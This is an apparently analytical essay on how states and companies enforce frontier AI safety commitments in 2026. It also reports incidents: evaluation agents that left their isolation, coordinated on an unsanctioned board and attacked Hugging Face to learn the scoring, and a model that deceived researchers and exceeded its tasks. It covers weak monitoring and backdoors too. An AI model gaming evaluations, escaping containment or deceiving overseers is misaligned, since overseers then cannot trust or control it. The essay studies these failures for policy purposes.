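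The Department of Energy shows that the government can do better. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. They and Anthropic also built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear requests. The agency and laboratories already had the weapons scientists and secure facilities, so they needed only access to the models, which Anthropic gave them.

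### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with hacking. It directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and under the order's own terms, nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

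The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary part. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the result covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The public cannot check this because the White House decided to share the details only with companies that might take part, as Forlini (2026) reported in August. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

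Some secrecy is arguably justified because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace, but it also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

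Lawyers disagree about how much power the order creates. The law firm Jones Walker says it has the outward form of oversight without "the ability to say no". Another analyst, in the legal forum Just Security, thinks the word "voluntary" understates the government's position. The NSA can designate a model by a secret procedure, and the government and the developer could then agree to keep it within a small circle indefinitely. The developer would still have to consent. A company that has seen the Fable 5 order might find it hard to refuse, but this would be informal bargaining power, which the government could use for many purposes besides safety.

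### Britain, the European Union and China

The strongest testing body and the strongest legal powers in the West are both outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, according to a comparison in ABC News, and said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. IFP calculates that the American government would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on the institute as a share of the national budget. But Britain set the institute up as a research body without regulatory powers, and it relies on developers' permission to test models before release.

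The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and administrators. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model directly or through experts it appoints, and order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has only been able to use these powers since August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement yet. The powers also cover only the European market, so a developer could keep a risky model out of Europe and go on using it in its home country.

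| Body | Size | Power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | None | Voluntary agreements |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year | None | Voluntary agreements |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Can, through the Commission, fine a provider or withdraw a model | Can demand it |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Large regulator with many other duties | Can refuse clearance for a public launch | Companies' assessments and filings |
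| CnAISDA (China) | Network of existing institutes | None | Depends on each member |

China's main regulator for AI, the Cyberspace Administration, has the authority that the American centre lacks. Companies file the results of their pre-launch security assessments with it. According to Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, compliance staff use the published requirements to determine what evidence the filing needs, and engineers then record the model's purpose, data, safety controls and test results as they build it. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. The regulator recorded 64 services in 2023 and apparently another 238 in 2024, and the total had reached 346 by April 2025.

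The figures show that China's regulator can handle hundreds of cases and that companies take the requirement seriously. So China is plainly not an area of limited statehood when the rule concerns political content. The figures cannot establish Hogue-Spears's conclusion that clear rules sped up launches, because more companies had a service to launch each year anyway.

On dangerous capabilities, however, Asia Society finds no Chinese agency with both the job of evaluating frontier risks and the authority to act on the results. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which foreigners often take for China's safety institute, is a network that does no testing itself, although some of its members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. Two months later, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance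 that covers weapons misuse and loss of control. Unlike the American nuclear laboratories, Chinese technical institutes do not seem to have arrangements for testing models under classified conditions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 gave an early indication of how American enforcement works after something goes wrong. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents, AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own, were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

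The hack did not involve a release. The June order gives the government access shortly before a company shares a model, and China's system applies before a public launch, so neither is designed to catch a model that escapes during an internal test. SB 53 did not cover the hack either, as the previous section explained.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Courts have long dealt with claims of that general kind, and the state did not need a new AI law to bring one. But it took four months to file, and a judgment may take years.

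A lawsuit can also give the government some of the information it lacks. If the case proceeds, California can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which is more than CAISSI can do under a voluntary agreement. The court would still need experts to advise it on whether the safeguards were adequate by the standards of July 2026, and many of the best-qualified experts work for OpenAI or its competitors.

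Enforcement after harm has occurred can still change behaviour, because other companies take note. Risse and Börzel cite research by Kathryn Sikkink which suggests that prosecutions after a transition to democracy improve human rights, and they think courts can partly compensate for weak enforcement elsewhere. The comparison holds for harms like the July break-in, where the company stays in business and someone is left to sue it. Deterrence is less reassuring for a catastrophe, which might happen only once.

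### Substitutes for the state

Risse and Börzel say that capacity-building can work either by strengthening the state or through "functional equivalents", a term they do not explain there. It generally means arrangements that do a job the state would otherwise do, such as private factory inspections in a country with few labour inspectors.

Companies often regulate themselves because they expect the government to impose something worse if they do not, a threat that political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. The government may never act, but companies must believe that it could. This threat is weakest in areas of limited statehood, where self-regulation is needed most.

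The federal government has done little to make that threat credible. On 29 September it announced a second executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the accord. The threat from California and the EU is more credible. But if officials cannot tell good tests from bad ones, a company has most reason to invest in precautions that look impressive.

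Outside evaluators are the most developed substitute. METR's report on the July break-in gave the public facts for which it would otherwise have had to rely on OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models and that government agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Private evaluators usually depend on the company they examine for access, and may hesitate to publish something that would end it.

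Insurers could help too. They have long inspected ships and boilers and charged careless owners more. To do the same for AI, they would need a record of past losses, which hardly exists for catastrophic risks, and developers would need to fear being held liable. Liability comes from courts, which are part of the state. An insurer or an evaluator can supply expertise that officials lack, but neither can force an unwilling developer to open its models to inspection or withdraw one.

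### Is it only a lack of will?

Governments' limited capacity to enforce rules may be partly a choice. The $84 million that IFP thinks the American centre needs is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, who said the Hugging Face hack underlined the urgency of the centre's work, proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

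The history of the June order supports the same conclusion. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version in May but dropped it after a few last-minute phone calls, although that version also disclaimed any mandatory authority (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). The version Trump signed in June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A lack of expertise does not explain why officials silenced the testers they had, or why the review period was cut, since a government short of experts would normally want more time with a model.

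Still, more money would not immediately solve every problem. IFP assumes a typical technical salary of about $195,000 and acknowledges that senior researchers would cost more than the normal federal pay scale allows. It also describes detecting backdoors (hidden instructions that make a model misbehave in response to a signal) as an open research problem, so a government with all the specialists it wanted might still be unable to certify that a model has none. Asia Society adds that responsibility is spread across so many agencies that even a clear decision from the top may have no effect.

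In the United States, unwillingness seems to explain most of the enforcement gap, and much of the inability follows from it. China's case is less certain because less information is public. Its filing system suggests that Beijing can build enforcement capacity quickly when it cares about a rule, but it has not yet done so for frontier risks. A government that has neglected its enforcement capacity for years will not gain it as soon as its politics change. If Congress passed a strict federal law tomorrow, a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director might well have to judge whether developers complied.

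## What changes when states commit but private developers must comply?

Even a government with enough staff and expertise would depend on private companies to keep most of its promises about frontier AI, because the companies train the models. This is decentralized implementation, which Risse and Börzel expect to weaken compliance because compliance then depends on negotiations among separate actors who may disagree.

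### Executions, mutilation and torture

The death penalty is the clearest example of a centralized practice, since a government can end executions by giving one order to people it employs. Female genital mutilation is at the other extreme. A government can sign a treaty against it and make it a crime, but families decide whether to cut their daughters, usually in private and under pressure from custom. To end the practice, many thousands of households have to change their minds. The people best placed to report a case are often relatives who approve of it.

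Even finding out how many families comply is hard. *Coercion versus facilitation* (2024), a study of the bans in Burkina Faso and Kenya, used a list experiment to get accurate answers. Researchers read half of the respondents a list of harmless statements, and the other half the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to the practice. The difference between the two groups' averages shows roughly how common the practice is.

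A government usually controls its army much better than its local police, so with torture it can face both situations. But centralization helps compliance only if the people in charge want to comply, because a chain of command also passes down orders to break a norm. Under President George W. Bush, the pressure to weaken the ban on torture came from the top of the American government, which endorsed waterboarding, and not from undisciplined soldiers.

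### Two questions in one condition

The condition covers both whether the actor that commits is also the one that must comply and how many actors must comply. The two are often correlated, as with executions and genital mutilation, but they can vary independently.

| | Few actors must comply | Many actors must comply |
|---|---|---|
| They made the commitment themselves | A developer follows its own safety framework | Thousands of companies sign a voluntary code |
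| Someone else made it | A state promises that frontier models will be safe | A state bans genital mutilation |

Government promises about frontier AI do badly on the first question, because a company that signed nothing cannot be accused of breaking its word. Critics have to shame the government instead, and the government then has to turn its promise into a law or a bargain. The company may also lobby against the law. Frontier AI does much better on the second question, because so few companies train the leading models.

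At the Seoul summit of May 2024, states and companies made separate promises. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, China did not sign the governments' declaration, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the company commitments.

The companies had also acted before the states did. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and the Seoul commitments drew on all three. By contrast, families that practise genital mutilation did not draft the ban before their government adopted it. The split between states and developers is therefore less damaging than the table suggests, because the main developers had already accepted a version of the norm, although they had worded that version themselves.

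### How many developers are there?

The answer depends on which companies count as frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the public the strongest models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, covers nine companies: those three plus Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and the French company Mistral. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, though some are well behind the leaders.

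All of these numbers are far smaller than the number of households or police stations in a country. Each developer also has managers who can stop a release. In this respect, frontier AI is more like the army than the police.

Having few developers is especially valuable because a single failure could cause a catastrophe. A family that abandons female genital cutting protects its daughters whatever its neighbours do, but eight careful developers offer little protection if a ninth releases a model able to help someone make a biological weapon. If each of *n* developers independently keeps a rule with probability *p*, all of them keep it with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 95%, that is 86% for three developers, 63% for nine and 36% for twenty. Real developers watch and copy one another, so their choices are not independent and the true figures could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows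 why a norm that three companies could probably keep might fail with twenty.

### What raises the number

Open-weight models most directly increase the number of actors who must comply. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor, repair or withdraw the copies that other people run, and those people can train the safeguards away. A rule about testing before release still applies to one company at one moment, but a rule about detecting misuse or reporting incidents now depends on everyone who runs a copy, and they are about as scattered as the families in the mutilation example.

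Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the index found that it had not done so. The index's evidence ends about two weeks before Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also lets more companies catch up. A developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The new model can gain these abilities without the tests and safeguards that the original model's developer applied.

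On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor.

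Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and the Chinese companies want credit for their own engineering. The answer affects how many developers must comply. If distillation is the main cause, the leading American companies can slow the others down by controlling access to their models, and the number stays close to three. If it is a minor cause, several Chinese companies could reach the same abilities even with better access controls, and they would have to comply too.

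Falling costs work more slowly. If the price of a given training run halved every year, a run that costs $400 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. The leaders would presumably have moved on to larger runs by then, so the number of companies at the frontier might not change. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even after better models exist. A rule about "the most capable models" may therefore always apply to a handful of companies, while a rule about a fixed level of danger would apply to more of them each year. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 would exempt many of the newcomers from the law's heaviest duties.

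### How well have developers kept their own promises?

If the split between states and companies were the main obstacle, developers should do well at keeping promises they made themselves. The most direct test is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight commitments that sixteen companies made in 2023 and 2024. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

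The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum members' higher scores look encouraging for a norm aimed at a few frontier companies, although some of the other ten hardly develop models at all, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same of companies with such different businesses. Some high marks also mean little. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

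The study is a better guide to what companies disclose than to what they do. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

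A simpler check is whether the signatories of the Seoul commitments published their safety frameworks by the February 2025 deadline. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by November 2025.

The companies that did publish frameworks often promised little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, so an outsider could hardly show that they had broken their word. These scores measure how much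 a company has put in writing, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends independent reviews. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66, where an A is worth 4), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*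 (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which reached a similar conclusion about eight companies. The experts grade against their own idea of good practice, so a company could keep all its promises and still do badly.

Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to China's regulations rather than to voluntary action by the companies. So in China, the state makes more of the commitments and the companies mostly follow. If the state has no rule on a danger, a company that waits for guidance has no reason to act on it.

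SB 53 adds little to this record so far, because California has not yet published any totals of incident reports and the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI is only an allegation.

METR has had a closer view of a company's internal work, because Anthropic gave it non-public material. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

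In October METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's later claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions. METR thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic had kept its promise to assess the risk and publish the result, but it relied on the assessment more than was justified. Anthropic had the highest grade in the index and had let a reviewer in, and there is no reason to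 think that its less open competitors would have done better.

### Unable or unwilling?

The 2013 book treats non-compliance under decentralized implementation as mainly involuntary, so it recommends capacity-building. This is plausible for a government that cannot reach every village. For frontier AI, its plausibility depends on whether the developers themselves are unable to do what they or their governments have promised.

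Some of the companies' failures are partly involuntary. Nobody yet knows how to rule out that a very capable model is concealing its aims, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly offered research plans where a framework should describe protections against loss of control. Companies also make mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi recounts several lapses discussed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In one, AI agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic's training process graded the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but is less useful for monitoring. It is hard to see why a company would do either on purpose, and better tools and procedures might have prevented both.

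A company can hardly claim to be unable to promise something that a competitor already promises. Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical framework that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks. The difference between that score and the median shows how much of its shortfall the typical company could close by adopting practices that competitors already use. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

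| Area | Median score | Best practice combined | Share of the shortfall already made up by a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 27% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 44% |

Governance includes appointing a senior risk officer and giving internal auditors a role. Neither needs a scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have done both for decades, and companies that spend billions of dollars on computing can afford an auditor. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, so missing knowledge may explain more of the gap there.

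The table cannot settle whether companies are able to comply. It could overstate a smaller company's ability, because a written promise costs less than the practice it describes and the company may be unable to afford what Anthropic or Google can. It could also understate ability, because all twelve companies may have avoided a promise that any of them could make. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. Defining that limit is partly a hard technical problem, but companies may also have avoided it because a clear limit would make violations easier to catch.

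Broken and withdrawn promises are better evidence that companies chose not to comply. Any company that can train a large model can write a framework, so a lack of capacity probably did not stop the eight signatories that had published none by November 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of them made a pause depend on what competitors do. Such a company may be willing to pause if the others do too, and neither training courses nor better tests would help it. It needs assurance about its competitors, which is easier to arrange among three companies than among twenty.

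OpenAI has shown that a developer can hold back a model when it wants to. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But during internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

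This is what one would hope for from a centralized organisation. OpenAI's tests found a problem, and its management stopped the release without an order from a court or regulator. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers would have disliked a model that lied to them and used their apps without permission. A harder test would be a model that served its customers perfectly but endangered other people, when a competitor was about to release something similar.

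A developer that cannot comply also differs from a government that cannot control its police. The government can't do without a police force while it learns to supervise one, but a developer that doesn't know how to make a model safe can decline to build or release it. The Seoul signatories promised to do this if they could not keep the risks below their own limits. Being unable to control a model is therefore a good excuse for the risk but a poor excuse for going ahead, because a company that knows it cannot keep a risk within its limit can choose to stop.

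The book's claim therefore only partly fits frontier AI. Capacity-building would help with tests, monitoring and research into loss of control, where even the best companies fall short. It would do little about missing frameworks, absent auditors or weakened pledges, which need legal duties, outside pressure or an agreement among competitors. The technical part of the compliance problem may well grow. If METR is right that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of what they could not yet do, each more capable model will depend more on safeguards that the company has not yet shown to be adequate.

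## When do companies give way to outside pressure?

Oil companies and shoe brands faced campaigns over their conduct long before AI developers did. In chapter 12 of *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf adapt the spiral model to companies, using the cases of Shell in Nigeria, Nike and its suppliers, and the trade in coltan, an ore that electronics manufacturers need. Shell and Nike conceded a good deal to their critics, while most buyers of coltan held out much longer.

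### The corporate spiral

A government in the denial phase often rejects the norm along with the accusation. Companies rarely do, because no firm wants to defend child labour or torture in public. Instead, they deny responsibility, arguing that the factory belongs to a contractor or that they don't control the police. If the pressure continues, a company makes a concession, such as adopting a code of conduct or meeting its critics. It may later institutionalize the norm by making a manager responsible for it, training staff and paying for inspections.

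Some companies then start promoting the norm to the rest of their industry, partly out of self-interest. A company that already complies has a reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule. Suppose its profit would be 5% of sales without inspections, and inspections cost it 3% of sales. If it pays alone, it loses more than half its profit. If a law makes every competitor pay too, they can all raise their prices, and customers bear much of the cost.

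### Shell, Nike and coltan

In November 1995 Nigeria's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists, who had campaigned against oil pollution on their land. Critics also blamed Shell because it was the government's business partner. Shell answered that a company must not interfere with a country's courts. Campaigners then organised consumer boycotts, which Risse and Börzel say cost the company serious revenue. In 1997 Shell added support for human rights to its business principles, and later helped draw up a voluntary code on security and human rights for oil and mining companies.

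The boycott's effect is hard to isolate because, in the same year, many European drivers also avoided Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. But Shell was vulnerable to both campaigns because drivers could easily fill up at another company's petrol station.

Nike owned almost none of the factories that made its shoes, and it said so when journalists reported low pay and abuse at factories in Indonesia in the early 1990s. It adopted a code for suppliers in 1992, but the criticism grew. In 1998 its co-founder Phil Knight admitted that the public associated Nike's products with slave wages and forced overtime, and promised a higher minimum age for workers and outside inspectors. Nike also helped found the Fair Labor Association, which holds competing brands to a common code.

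Promoting a norm does not guarantee compliance with it. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke and colleagues studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers and concluded that monitoring alone had achieved limited results.

Coltan contains tantalum, a metal used in capacitors for phones and computers. Around 2000, armed groups in the eastern Congo were making money from coltan mines. The ore passed from diggers to traders, exporters, smelters and component makers before it reached a company that consumers had heard of. Most of the companies along the way had no public brand, and each could say it relied on its suppliers' word. In 2002, a United Nations panel named dozens of companies for breaking international guidelines in the Congo, but few shoppers could have boycotted them.

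Companies began to trace the ore more seriously after the United States Congress passed a law in 2010 that requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to report whether certain minerals in their products come from the Congo or its neighbours. Auditors concentrated on the smelters, because there are few of them and almost all the ore passes through one. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since thousands of businesses build products on a handful of models. A rule that covers the developers affects all those products, even if their users don't know whose model they contain.

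### The Global Compact

Many companies have also joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative launched in 2000. Members accept principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report each year on their progress. The Compact has expelled thousands of companies that failed to report, but because it does not inspect its members, a company that files a flattering report may keep its membership.

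In chapter 11 of the 2013 book, Wagaki Mwangi, Lothar Rieth and Hans Peter Schmitz place more hope in the Compact's local networks. In these national groups, companies compare practices and learn from one another, so the networks work mainly through persuasion and capacity-building. They are more useful to a company that wants to comply but does not know how than to one that joined to use the logo.

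Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight under the White House's September 2026 accord on frontier AI. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Until it does, the accord resembles the Compact, but with fewer members and no published rule for expelling one.

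### Consumers, business customers and courts

OpenAI is the developer most like Nike, because hundreds of millions of people know ChatGPT by name and can switch to a competitor in minutes. But a boycott needs a harm that people recognise and blame on the brand. Shoppers could see a photograph of a child stitching a Nike football, but a skipped test for biological weapons risk produces no such image. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which care a great deal about reliability and data security but have much less reason to care about a danger that would fall mostly on other people.

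Lawsuits have changed companies' conduct most clearly where a model harmed an identifiable person. Character.AI runs a service on which people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued it after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families sued too, and in November 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In a similar case, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company responded the following month by introducing parental controls.

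Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits mentioned in Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) may have contributed, but the company also had other troubles, having turned away its youngest users. When it proposed to sell its business, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December the company said that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and that the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

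These cases support the book's claim about material vulnerability, since a lawsuit that could ruin Character.AI might barely affect a company as large as Google. They also suggest that courts are limited in addressing catastrophic risk, because they need a victim, an injury and a plausible chain of causes, and none of these exists until the catastrophe has happened. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July hack is an exception because the models' behaviour had already caused damage.

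### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into safety levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The wording was less firm than many people remembered. In the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind.

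Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. GovAI identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly produce a result none of them wants. The risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, so a company that pauses alone may achieve little. Anthropic added that if it paused alone, it would fall behind, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement that Firstpost reported.

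*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside Anthropic, says the old policy had always allowed the company to revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi recounts that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. They asked why anyone else would make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep its own. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, a critical commentary, takes the competition argument seriously but argues that it proves less than it seems to. If a company cannot keep a promise when competition becomes intense, the commentary argues, that is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises.

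The critics are right about this, and Anthropic's own reasoning supports them. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when competitors are close. Anthropic had strong competitors in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen the difficulty. But a pause by one company could make the world less safe by giving the lead to a more careless one. That risk depends on how far ahead the careful company is and how careless the others are, and outsiders can't estimate either very well.

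Assurance that competitors will stop is also enough only if each company would then stop too. If a company would instead use the chance to get ahead, the companies need someone who can punish it for continuing. Anthropic says it would stop if the others did, but a company that would continue has every reason to say the same.

The argument from competition also resembles the denials in the corporate spiral. Nike pointed to its contractors, coltan buyers pointed to their suppliers, and Anthropic points to its competitors. All of them accept the norm but put part of the responsibility on someone else. Anthropic's excuse is better, because Nike could choose its contractors and inspect their factories, while Anthropic has no such power over OpenAI.

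The new policy replaced the pause with published goals and target dates. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method for getting round the company's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses combined. Anthropic reports that it reached this goal in October, ahead of schedule. Outsiders can check such goals more easily than a vague threshold, but missing one does not oblige the company to stop.

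### Resignations, a stock market listing and a delay

Anthropic's decision gave its critics something to use against it, as a tactical concession does in the original model. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". One of the reasons the organisers gave was the dropped commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

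Investors seemed unmoved. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the listing raised $81 billion, the most on record. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Risse and Börzel argue that shaming requires an audience that matters to the accused and believes in the norm. Investors matter a great deal to Anthropic, but most of them were buying a share of its profits, and a charge that it builds AI too quickly may even have made the shares more appealing to them.

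Staff are a more promising audience. Few people can do the most advanced research, other companies want to hire them, and many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned of human extinction and thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

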